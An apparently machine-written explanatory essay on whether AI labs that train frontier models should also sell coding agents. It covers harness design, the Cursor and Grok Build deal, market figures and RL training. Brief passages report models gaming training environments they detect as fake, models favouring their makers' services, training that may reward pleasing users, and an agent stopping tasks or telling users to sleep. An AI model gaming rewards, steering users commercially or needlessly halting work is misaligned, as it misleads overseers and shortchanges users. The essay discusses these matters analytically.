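# Should the companies that train frontier AI models also sell coding agents?

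## Coding agents and the companies that sell them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs computer code over many steps to finish a task. In late 2026 the best-known coding agents come from the companies that train the AI models inside them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex, Google sells several tools, and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026, sells Grok Build. These companies also sell access to their models to other firms, some of which build their own coding agents. Those firms can therefore depend on a competitor for the most important part of their product. People disagree about whether the model makers should sell both models and agents, and much of that disagreement depends on which piece of software does what.

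### How an agent fixes a bug

The model in a coding agent is a large neural network that takes in text and returns text. Its output may be an explanation, some code, or a request in a fixed format to do something, such as open a file. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so a second piece of software, the harness, runs the action and feeds the result back. The harness also supplies the model's instructions and tools. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) builds a small harness from scratch and follows a single request through it.

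Suppose a developer's online shop charges for shipping twice whenever a customer changes the delivery address. The developer types a sentence describing the problem. The harness combines that sentence with the product's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (search the code, read a file, edit a file, run a command) and whatever earlier history fits, then sends it all to the model. In Li's design the model has only the text sent with the current call, so the harness has to send the background again every time.

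The first reply is probably a tool call, an action the model requests through the harness. Here it might be a search of the project for the word "shipping". Before running the search, the harness checks that the tool exists and that the request has the right form. If the check fails, the harness returns a rejection to the model. If it succeeds, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the next package. Later calls read the file that adds up an order and change the faulty line. Some products can pause before any editing starts. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, for example, describes a plan mode in which the user can approve the agent's plan, comment on single steps or rewrite the plan entirely.

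The next call runs the project's tests. Suppose one fails because the edit also removed shipping from orders whose address never changed. The failure message goes back to the model like any other result, the model edits the code again, and this time the tests pass. The model's next reply contains no calls, so the loop ends. The harness saves a record of the exchange and notifies the developer, who keeps the change, alters it or throws it away. The record is separate from the code, and in Li's design the file stays edited even if the harness fails to save the record.

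In most commercial products the model runs on its maker's servers. Outside companies pay to use it through an API (application programming interface), which takes in the package of text and returns the reply. They usually pay by the token, a fragment of a word. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis of Anthropic's finances, gives the listed price of the model Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million returned. If the shipping bug takes 12 calls with 25,000 tokens in each package, and the replies total 10,000 tokens, the fix costs $3.50 before any discount for repeated text, including $3 for the packages. A harness can lower the cost of using the same model by sending smaller packages, but if it sends the wrong files, even a good model can perform badly.

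### Labs, application builders and companies that are both

A lab is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, and sells access to them. An application builder sells a product that runs on models it usually buys from a lab. In the shipping example, a developer using Claude Code gets both the harness and the model from one company, while a developer using an Anthropic model inside Grok Build deals with two companies, even if only one sends a bill.

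Anthropic is an AI lab that sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic also has a developer platform that lets other firms build the Claude models into their products, with access either directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of these firms sell coding software.

SpaceX's position is more complicated. It trains the Grok models and supplies them to developers who use Grok Build, but it also buys models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and offers those in the same product. It competes with all three companies for the same developers. If a developer switches from Codex to Grok Build but keeps using an OpenAI model there, OpenAI loses a customer for its product but still sells the use of its model through SpaceX. Whether OpenAI comes out ahead depends on how much it earns in each case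 and on what else it gains from having the developer use its own product.

### From bought models to Grok Build

The first widely used coding products ran on models bought from other companies. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, released Copilot in 2021 with a model supplied by OpenAI. A start-up called Anysphere launched its coding assistant, Cursor, in 2023, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI was an early supplier to Cursor, and its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) puts the relationship at nearly four years. Tools of that period were modest; Cursor, for example, started out by completing the next few lines of code (Cursor, 2026).

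The labs then launched their own products. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a program that runs in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. OpenAI's Codex tool followed in April 2025, reusing the name of the model behind the first Copilot. It did badly at first, and 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, blames poor support for Windows and OpenAI's treatment of Codex as a research project, with far fewer resources than ChatGPT had. Google released its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, in June 2025 and a coding editor, Antigravity, that November. Musk's xAI was the last of the four. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported on 14 May 2026 that the company's first coding agent was Grok Build, a terminal program for paying subscribers.

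By then SpaceX had a second way into the coding-agent market. In April 2026 its AI unit and Cursor had agreed to develop models together. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that the agreement allowed SpaceX either to invest $10 billion in Cursor or to buy it for $60 billion. The two companies released a jointly trained model, Grok 4.5, in July. Cursor called it the first model it had built for more than software engineering, which means that Cursor had already built models for software engineering and was no longer purely an application builder even before a lab owned it.

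SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, paying entirely in its own shares. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, puts Cursor's implied value at $60 billion but the purchase price under US accounting rules at $42.5 billion, with a further $23.4 billion in share awards tied to employees' future service. In its announcement, Cursor emphasized that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

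On 30 November SpaceX retired the Cursor name. The former Cursor desktop application is now called Grok Build, and the terminal program that first had that name is now its companion. SpaceX says that it rewrote the application from scratch, but Bonifacic (2026) points out in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps the agent harness that made Cursor popular. The terminal program now runs on that harness too. Grok Build still offers other companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI gave notice in August that it would stop supplying Cursor but reversed the decision on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The choice of models matters commercially because, in Ehsan's account, developers had liked Cursor partly for seeming neutral about whose model they used. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who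 now runs AI software at SpaceX's AI unit, says that the company is "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models.

### Who leads the market

As of August 2026, Claude Code leads on revenue. The data tracker TickerTrends estimated its annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a full year) at $15.1 billion on 10 August, according to 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Anthropic has not published a figure to check this outside estimate against, but the general trend is believable. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also reports that Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in February, where the series in the Chinese article begins. The estimates then pass $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June, before growth slows sharply. Claude Code's revenue grew by an estimated 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex.

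Codex's user numbers, however, have grown very fast. OpenAI's head of Codex said in late August that the product had passed 20 million active users that week. It had about 600,000 a week at the start of the year, and 虎嗅网 puts its first-quarter audience at less than a quarter of Claude Code's. Not all of this growth is in coding. Internal OpenAI figures that the broadcaster CNBC obtained give roughly 20 million weekly users for the company's coding and office-work agents together, and in June about a fifth of Codex users were not developers. There is no matching count for Claude Code, so the 20 million figure cannot show which product has more users. It is also unknown how many of those users will become well-paying business customers.

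Cursor is smaller, but its figure is more reliable because it is booked revenue. Ehsan reports $608 million for the 48 days from the closing of the purchase to 30 September, a rate of roughly $4.6 billion a year and a little under a third of the August estimate for Claude Code. Laura Bratton reports in The Information that Claude Code took the lead when companies moved to it in large numbers between the end of 2025 and the early months of 2026, in many cases at the expense of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Many large customers have since stayed with it despite rising bills and a much stronger Codex.

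Percentage shares deserve more suspicion than any of these. The venture firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and gave Anthropic 54% of the coding category. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which relays the result, notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The survey is also a year old, and the leading product's revenue has since grown about sixfold in six months. The usage tracker CostHawk found that Claude Code accounted for 88.9% of all the tokens its sample consumed, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀”，Claude Code 吃掉近九成Token，OpenAI 抢用户败在“小气”上？* (2026). But the sample was 100 heavy users, 96 of whom used Claude Code, and the same article says that Claude Code consumes about three times as many tokens as Codex on identical tasks. If every other tool in the sample used as few tokens as Codex for the same work, Claude Code's share of the work done would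 be closer to 73%. That would still be a big lead among those 100 people, but it is weak evidence of what anyone else uses.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, for everything the two companies sell. The TickerTrends estimate of Claude Code's revenue is somewhat less than a quarter of Anthropic's total. API and model sales bring in the larger part, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a reprint of the article with the TickerTrends figures. Anthropic therefore has a lot to lose by driving away the companies that build on its models. But only some of those companies make coding tools, and the total doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic would lose without them.

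All the product figures for Claude Code and Codex predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which Grok Build, a competitor to Codex, now also offers. The products' ranking may have changed since.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether labs should sell coding agents tend to slide between three questions, and the Cursor purchase raises all of them.

One question is whether integration, meaning a single company making both model and product, gives developers something better. Cursor said in August that joining SpaceX would bring customers "more capable models at lower cost". Comparing the quality and price of the work the same model does in its maker's harness and in someone else's would provide some evidence about that claim.

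Whether integration harms competition is a separate question from how good the product is. Claude Code could be the best coding agent on the market because Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, and Anthropic could still have the means and motive to give rival builders worse access to its models. A lab with a mediocre agent could also treat its rivals fairly. The relevant evidence is in contracts, prices, release dates and refusals to supply.

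The last question, whether integration trains models well and safely, gets the least attention in coverage of the market. Each bug fix leaves a record of what the agent did and whether the developer kept the result. If the product's terms allow it, the company that owns the product may be able to train its next model on these records. That might produce a model that fixes more bugs, but it might also produce one that is better at writing changes developers accept, including changes with faults nobody notices until later. A rule that guaranteed Grok Build a steady supply of OpenAI's models would protect its customers' choice of model, but it would not stop SpaceX from training Grok on the changes those customers accept.

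## How a product's design and use enter a model's training

A coding product can shape the model inside it in four ways. The company can train the model on the changes that customers accept, let it practise in a copy of the product, and turn failures from real use into new practice tasks. Developers also publish code that agents write, and later models may learn from it. Owning the product matters much more for some of these routes than for others. Anyone can collect public code, but a record of which changes developers accepted exists only if the product's owner chose to keep one.

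All four change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. An application builder that rents a model can rewrite its harness's instructions every day without changing the weights.

### Practice in a copy of the product

Labs begin by training a model on enormous amounts of text and code. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and act as an agent. For coding agents, a central part of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Building Cursor Composer* (Robinson, 2025) describes this process for Cursor's first agent model. The model received a request and a snapshot of some code, and made tool calls until it was done. It then started again from the same point, perhaps choosing different calls. The software scored the results,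 compared the attempts and updated the weights.

A common way to make that comparison is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

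Training makes every token the model produced in that attempt more likely in future if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change grows with the size of the advantage.

In the example of the shop that charges twice for shipping, the model makes eight attempts to fix the bug, and six pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or +0.58, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or −1.73. Each failure weighs three times as much as each success because there are a third as many failures. If all eight attempts passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, which is a good reason to give it harder tasks as it improves.

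Now suppose the two failures came from the format of the edit, not from shipping. The edit tool in this harness requires the exact text to replace, followed by the new text, and in the six successful attempts the model writes its edit that way. In the other two, it finds the same faulty line and has the right correction, but sends it as a patch with line numbers, a format that some other product might use. The harness rejects the call. The model keeps sending the same kind of patch until it runs out of steps, so the file never changes and the tests fail.

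The advantage of −1.73 applies to every token of those two attempts, including the sensible search that found the file. But the six successful attempts begin with the same search, and there it gets +0.58 each time. Before rounding, the six positive advantages and the two negative ones add up to zero, so the effects on the steps that all eight attempts share cancel out. (Standard GRPO also adjusts for the length of each attempt, which makes the cancellation inexact.) The remaining effect pushes the model towards the exact-text edit and away from the numbered patch. The model has learned a convention of this particular product, even though nobody wrote a rule about edit formats and the tests check only what the shop charges. In a harness that expected numbered patches, the same arithmetic would have pushed the model towards those instead.

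In real training, a malformed call can still be rewarded. If the model sends one, reads the rejection, gets the format right the second time and passes the tests, the bad call receives +0.58 along with everything else the model did. A harness that silently repairs bad calls hides the mistake completely. A company that wants clean calls may therefore have to penalise bad ones directly, or make the training copy of the harness stricter than the product.

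### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both remedies. Cursor was still independent when it trained the model. It started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had published, and trained it further on a large body of code. Cursor then ran RL in what it calls the same harness that the finished model would use.

The model could read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web, and search code by exact text or by meaning. Search by meaning depends on services outside the project's files, so Cursor kept a second, "shadow" deployment of its production backend to handle the model's calls during training. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. The platform that supplied these machines also runs Cloud Agents, a feature Cursor sells. The training setup differed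 from the product only where Cursor wanted it to. Some tools checked their arguments more strictly than in production, "to encourage more precise model behavior", and Cursor removed certain tools to make the model easier to steer.

Cursor rewarded correct, succinct code that followed good engineering practice. It added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits that annoy users of its product, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also watched for odd behaviour and sometimes added a reward to correct it. At one point the model was writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used none of its tools except the terminal. The weights of these rewards are not public. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*,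 an interview with him and an engineer from a supplier.

One term in the reward shows how a judgement about users' patience can end up in the weights. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Cursor has not given its values, but with *k* = 1 and *q* = 2 the formula reduces to *x* / (1 + *x*). Going from one unit of effort to two then raises the penalty by 0.17, and going from ten to eleven raises it by less than 0.01. Cursor reasons that people notice each extra step on an easy request and hardly notice it on a long one. Under this penalty, the model learned, among other things, to make several tool calls at once.

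Cursor compares groups of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the shipping example, its advantages would be +0.25 and −0.75. The division matters most when every attempt succeeds. Suppose all eight fixes are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they took slightly longer. Standard GRPO turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so a trivial difference in length would affect the model more than a successful fix did in the earlier example. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005.

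Cursor moved part of the harness's job into the model. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, which then has to be condensed. Composer 2 writes its own summaries partway through an attempt, and the final reward applies to each summary as well, so the model learns which details it will need later. Cursor reports that this caused fewer errors than using a separate prompt to compress the history.

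The report's general reason for making the copy faithful is that a model does better when training resembles use. Cassano gives two more specific reasons. First, some of Cursor's tools are hard to describe briefly in a prompt, but practice can teach a model the best way to use them; he thinks Composer could use them properly with no prompt at all. Second, a model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and then tries tricks that earn reward there but it would not use in production.

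These reasons are plausible, but Cursor has not published the obvious test, which is to train the same model in a cruder copy of the product and compare the results. On CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, but that gain combines the effects of extra training on code, RL and familiarity with the harness. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's harness, but its developers published a score of 73.0. At least some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from Kimi doing badly in an unfamiliar harness, and only experiments with the same model in several harnesses can settle this. The evidence is better for one tool, search by meaning. In Cursor's tests of questions about a codebase, it improved the first Composer's results by 23.5%, which Robinson credits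 to practice with the tool. But nearly every other model in the test also improved without that practice, so the tool itself must account for part of the gain.

The owner of a coding product chooses its tools and edit format, but the company that holds the model's weights decides whether to train on them. A single company made both decisions for Composer 2, as Anthropic does for Claude Code with a Claude model. A lab that sold only API access would still learn a lot about its customers' designs, including their formats, because every call contains the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, though the lab's terms may limit how it can use them. The software behind the tools is harder to copy. Each attempt in reinforcement learning takes its own path and can produce new search queries, so the lab would need a working search tool, not just recordings of what Cursor's search returned for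 earlier queries.

It could get one without buying Cursor. A lab can train in open-source harnesses such as OpenCode, which accept models from many companies. A customer can also open its own product to the trainer. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Cursor during RL, tells Sequoia Capital that his company normally leaves the environments on the customer's side and has the training software call the real production system. SpaceX and Cursor released the jointly trained Grok 4.5 before SpaceX had completed its purchase. Training in a product requires access to it, which ownership guarantees but a contract can also provide.

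### Logged sessions as examples and scores

A company can use a session with a real user to train a model in two ways. It can treat the session as an example to imitate, with the text the harness sent as the input and the model's reply as the target, which makes similar replies more likely. It can also use the user's reaction as a score, in place of a test result. Both uses require the product to have recorded something that distinguishes good sessions from bad ones.

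In the shipping example, a product might record that the developer pressed "accept", rewrote two lines by hand, or undid the whole change an hour later. The interface's design determines which of these records the product can keep. In a typical Claude Code session, the user writes about four prompts and each sets off around ten actions, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A single accept button at the end would yield one label for all of the roughly forty actions, while a button for each changed file would yield several. If the product applies edits automatically, it has no acceptances to record, and an undo becomes much more informative.

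Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people. It is a labour economics study and describes no training on the sessions, but it shows the kind of information a product's owner can extract from its logs. The study used a model to assess from each transcript whether the user had succeeded. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed hard evidence, such as a commit (a saved set of changes) that matched the work, passing tests, or the user saying that the result was right. A separate score tracked signs of trouble, including errors, repeated attempts and complaints.

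The choice of label greatly affects which sessions count as successes. Of the sessions by users the classifier rated as novices, 15% were verified successes and 77% at least partly succeeded. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 28–33% and 91–92%. A company that trained only on verified successes would discard most of the sessions that at least partly succeeded, and it would keep about twice as large a share of experienced users' sessions as of novices'. Managers had the highest verified success rate when writing code, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suspects this is partly because managers are more likely to tell the agent when it has got something right. If so, training on that label would partly reward a model for pleasing users who give feedback. Anthropic also cannot see whether anyone went on to use the code.

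GRPO also fits these records poorly, because it needs several attempts at the same task. Dzhulgakov says a simulation can make 16 or 128 attempts from one prompt, while a live user's request yields only one. A single attempt has no group mean, so the training software needs another baseline to tell good work from an easy request. Cursor also trains on live users' reactions, but only after simulated practice has made a model good enough to release.

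A lab without its own coding product would not see which buttons developers click, or what they type into their own editors unless the agent later rereads the file. It would still see anything that returns through the API, such as a failed test, a commit that the agent made in the terminal, or an angry next message. Most of the evidence in Anthropic's study is of this kind, since its classifiers read transcripts. The product owner therefore sees less extra information than the phrase "usage data" suggests, though undos and hand corrections may be the most informative part of it. An application builder sees every click but cannot train the model it rents, and it can further limit what the lab sees by trimming or summarising the history before each call.

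### Failures as new tasks and tests

When an agent fails and a person then solves the problem, the product has a record showing that the task was too hard for the model but can be solved. Cline, a coding agent that runs on many companies' models, has built a system to turn such records into training tasks. *Hard-Won Lessons from Building Effective AI Coding Agents* (Pash, 2025) describes the system, which covers users who opt in and whose projects are open source.

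Suppose the agent fails to fix the double shipping charge, and the developer later fixes it by hand. Cline's system first checks that the original version of the code is still available. It reads the first request and the later messages to work out what the developer wanted, since the first message may not make that clear, and finds the commit that solved the problem. Then it rebuilds the code as it was before and after the fix, and confirms that the bug and the solution are real. It packages the earlier version with everything needed to run it, and deletes the project's version history so that the model cannot look up the answer.

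The last step is to write a verifier, the test that decides the reward. Pash compares a good one to a kettle's whistle, which sounds when the water boils, whether the heat comes from gas, induction or a campfire. For the shop, a good verifier changes an address and checks that the customer pays for shipping once, while one that requires the fix to be in the same function as the developer's would fail correct solutions that look different. With the verifier written, a model can attempt the task eight times and learn from the results by GRPO. Pash took about sixteen hours to build his first environment by hand, and the later process takes less than twenty minutes per task.

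Cline rejects trivial requests and generic ones, such as building a standard web application from scratch. Any company that used this method would also exclude problems that developers gave up on, because there is no human solution to check against. The resulting tasks would be harder than ordinary work but easier than the hardest work.

Pash asserts that the major labs already do something similar with their own data, but gives no evidence for it. Cursor documents two related practices for measuring models. It built a quiz called FreshBench from moments when earlier Composer models had to look things up in a library's source code or on the web, and used it when choosing Kimi K2.5 as the base for Composer 2. CursorBench comes from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its task descriptions have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks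 Cursor examined, and its median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10.

That gap is probably the hardest for a lab without a product to fill. Such a lab has plenty of code to train on. Cassano says that Cursor buys no training environments from outside vendors because GitHub already supplies an enormous number of working projects. Those projects often include the human fix. An API-only lab would also have the original request and the failed attempt in its own traffic. But it lacks the link between that attempt and the fix, a link that a product running on the developer's machine can routinely record. The lab might find the matching commit in public if the project is open source, but the fix to a private project may never leave the customer's computer.

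### Agent-written code in public

Developers publish code that their coding agents write, and any company that gathers public repositories for training can pick it up, including competitors of the agent's maker. Training on this code can be a loose form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The amount of such code has grown very quickly in 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's figures for pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of them in March and more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million pull requests. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that developers uploaded code to GitHub more often in the past year than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

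This 40% is not a share of the public code that a lab might collect. Private repositories hold about 82% of the source code on GitHub, according to *GitHub*, an article on the German technology site heise. Agents' share is much lower in counts of open-source work alone. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that agents' share of pull requests in a million important open-source repositories rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for commits with some trace of an agent. Among projects with at least one such commit, agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Detectable agent commits must make up an even smaller share across all public code.

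In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues found that adoption of coding agents in new projects was more than twice as high as in their earlier sample. For that sample, *Agentic Much?* (2026) reported traces of a coding agent in between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects by February. They also saw strong signs of use that their methods had missed.

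What these methods miss depends heavily on how each product signs its work. Claude Code often adds a line to the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits when they searched only for Claude's own account, and 850,157 when they included these signatures. A separate dataset attributes 814,522 pull requests to Codex, but its name appears on just 843 commits, because projects usually merge its work in a way that erases the agent's authorship. Cursor leaves no detectable trace in commits. The choice of how to sign commits affects every other lab's training data, because a lab that wants to exclude agent-written code, or give it less weight, can easily find much of Claude Code's output in commits but will struggle to find Codex's there.

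It is unclear whether a lab should want to exclude generated code from its training data. Khosravani and Mockus mention the concern that such code could degrade the training data of later models, but they don't measure this effect. Their figures on quality are mixed but fairly reassuring. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects, while the open-source agent OpenHands did somewhat worse than humans. However, a low revert rate is weak evidence of quality, because developers don't revert code when they haven't noticed its faults.

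Coding agents leave a recognisable style in the pull requests they submit. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, with an F1 score of 97.2%. The F1 score combines how often the classifier's identifications are right with how many it finds. Most of the distinguishing features are in commit messages and pull request descriptions. Claude Code is the only agent whose most distinctive features are in the code itself, in its use of comments and conditional statements. A model trained on the code alone would absorb less of each product's style than the score suggests.

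The choice of libraries and online services could matter more commercially, because a later model that copies those choices would send business to particular companies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents used a wide range of libraries, importing 3,988 different external packages across 7,888 pull requests. But earlier studies of models answering small, self-contained coding questions had found much narrower preferences.

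But variety across thousands of projects doesn't rule out bias in individual choices between competing suppliers. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, set models 20 programming tasks, such as storing files or translating text, for which several companies sell comparable services. They measured how often a model chose services from its own maker or a close partner, and subtracted the rate at which three unaffiliated models chose the same ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models when it simply wrote code, and 39.2 points more often when it worked as an agent. All seven affiliated models that they tested as agents favoured services from their own maker or its close partner. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in its first file, Google accounted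 for about 90% of the choices in later files whose tasks didn't require a Google service.

The agents in that experiment ran mainly in OpenCode, so the models' preference for their makers' services did not come from the makers' own coding agents. The experiment did not include Anthropic's models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is now several generations old. Catal and colleagues make no claim about what caused the preference. A model could favour its maker's services because of a deliberate choice in post-training, or because the training data contained more of that company's documentation.

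If agents write such preferences into public code, models trained on that code could pick them up, and agents using those models could then publish more code with the same preferences. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies involved training a model on agent-written code, so the effect on later models remains an inference. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same public code, removing the agents' contributions for one of them, and comparing which services the two models choose. Removing those contributions would be difficult because some agents' commits carry no signature.

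## The case for labs selling their own coding products

Anthropic built its coding agent to speed up its own research and only later decided to sell it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a lab had ended up with the leading product when other companies could have built one. Amodei answered that Anthropic already had models that were good at coding. Around the start of 2025, he judged that such models could noticeably speed up an AI company's research, but researchers needed a harness to use them that way. He encouraged staff to experiment with one, and it spread quickly through the company. Amodei took its popularity among Anthropic's many hundreds of people writing code as a sign that it would sell, because he thought they were similar enough to outside developers.

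He also gave a reason for a lab in particular to make such a product. Anthropic develops the model and knows what its own staff most need from it, which he thinks creates a feedback loop. Patel took this to mean that a developer notices a weakness and Anthropic fixes it in the next model. Amodei called that "one version of it" and also described "the ordinary product iteration", in which staff use Claude Code every day and quickly tell the team what is wrong. Many of their complaints can be fixed by changing only the harness, which a company using another lab's model can also do. Amodei said this internal feedback mattered more in the early days, before millions of outsiders used the product.

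### Staff as the first users

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of the Claude Code team describes how the staff testing works. New features go first to everyone at Anthropic and to some early customers. The team releases a feature more widely only if enough of them keep using it. It also turns common complaints into tests for later versions. Users complain, for example, when Claude Code tells them it is time to go to sleep, or when it stops after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue. Wu says the team works closely with the people who train the models, but gives no example of a complaint that changed a model.

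In Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, says that OpenAI decided to release its desktop app only when the app had become "super popular internally". On the podcast Dev Interrupted, he describes a complaint that Codex lost track of its work in long sessions. This happened because the harness condensed the history by a fixed rule. OpenAI trained the model to condense the history itself and removed the rule, and Sottiaux says that complaints almost stopped. In his view, only a company that makes both the harness and the model can choose which of them to fix. That is true, but the company need not be a frontier lab. Cursor was still independent when it trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries.

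Google's coding editor, Antigravity, is the clearest example of a product changing a model. In the talk *Defying Gravity*, Hou (2025), Antigravity's head of product engineering, describes a "research and product flywheel". Antigravity's agent produces plans, diagrams and screen recordings, which Google calls artifacts, so that a person can check its work without reading a long log. Early artifacts were poor, and Hou doubts that ordinary training data contained anything like them. The product team worked with Google's researchers until the model improved, and Gemini 3 Pro handled artifacts well at launch. When the agent struggled to control a web browser, the two groups found faults in the harness's tools and, apparently, in the training data. Hou says that daily use revealed gaps that formal evaluations could not.

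Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's AI Studio and the Gemini API, makes a stronger claim in Sequoia Capital's *Why the Model Eats the Harness*: it is very hard, he thinks, to make a great model for long coding tasks without a product that does such tasks. Google realised this, he says, and its deal with the coding start-up Windsurf brought in the people who built Antigravity. Google also has more than 100,000 engineers who can try its models and take part in live experiments. Yet about six months after Antigravity's launch, the interviewer said her developer friends were split between Claude and Codex, and few used Gemini. Kilpatrick replied that model progress takes time. That may be right, but Google's experience so far suggests that a lab can have its own product and many staff testers without winning over developers.

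A lab's own staff are also unusual customers. Google's employees used Antigravity 2.0 before its release, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE* reports that outside users complained about bugs, poor design and how fast it used up their quotas. Engineers whose employer runs the servers are unlikely to worry much about quotas. In Sequoia Capital's *Building an Ecosystem, not a Walled Garden*, Katelyn Lesse, one of the leaders of Anthropic's developer platform, calls it a trap to design too closely around internal users, and says her team often gives outside customers early access while staff are still testing.

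### Paying for the next model

Labs need revenue while they are still paying to train new models. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example with invented numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion that second year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year. A lab that used all its computing power for training would have no revenue, and Amodei says it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's computing power.

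Selling coding products helps labs because companies buy them readily. Amodei says large businesses have adopted Claude Code much faster than they adopted the plain API. Angela Jiang, who leads the developer platform with Lesse, told Sequoia Capital that Anthropic tends to enter markets that are "token hungry", where finishing one task makes the customer want to start another. Coding is her main example, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, from June 2026, describes coding tools as a bright spot for labs whose sales of model access have not covered the cost of developing the models.

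A product's sales overstate what it adds to a lab's income, however. Suppose a developer pays another company $100 a month for a coding agent, and that company pays Anthropic $60 of it to use its model. If the developer switches to Claude Code at the same price, Anthropic gains only $40, which also has to cover the product's staff and support. A customer who would never have used an Anthropic model elsewhere adds the full $100. The revenue estimates for Claude Code do not separate these two kinds of customer, so it is unclear how much training money Anthropic would lose if it sold only API access.

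Amodei does not expect applications to replace the API. He thinks labs will always want outside companies to experiment with their models, because rapid progress can make any existing product irrelevant and keeps opening up uses that nobody has tried. The revenue argument is therefore a reason to sell products in addition to API access.

### One mark-up instead of two

There is also an economic argument that integration can benefit customers. When a lab and a builder each add a profit margin, the final price can be higher and their combined profit lower than if they were one company, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

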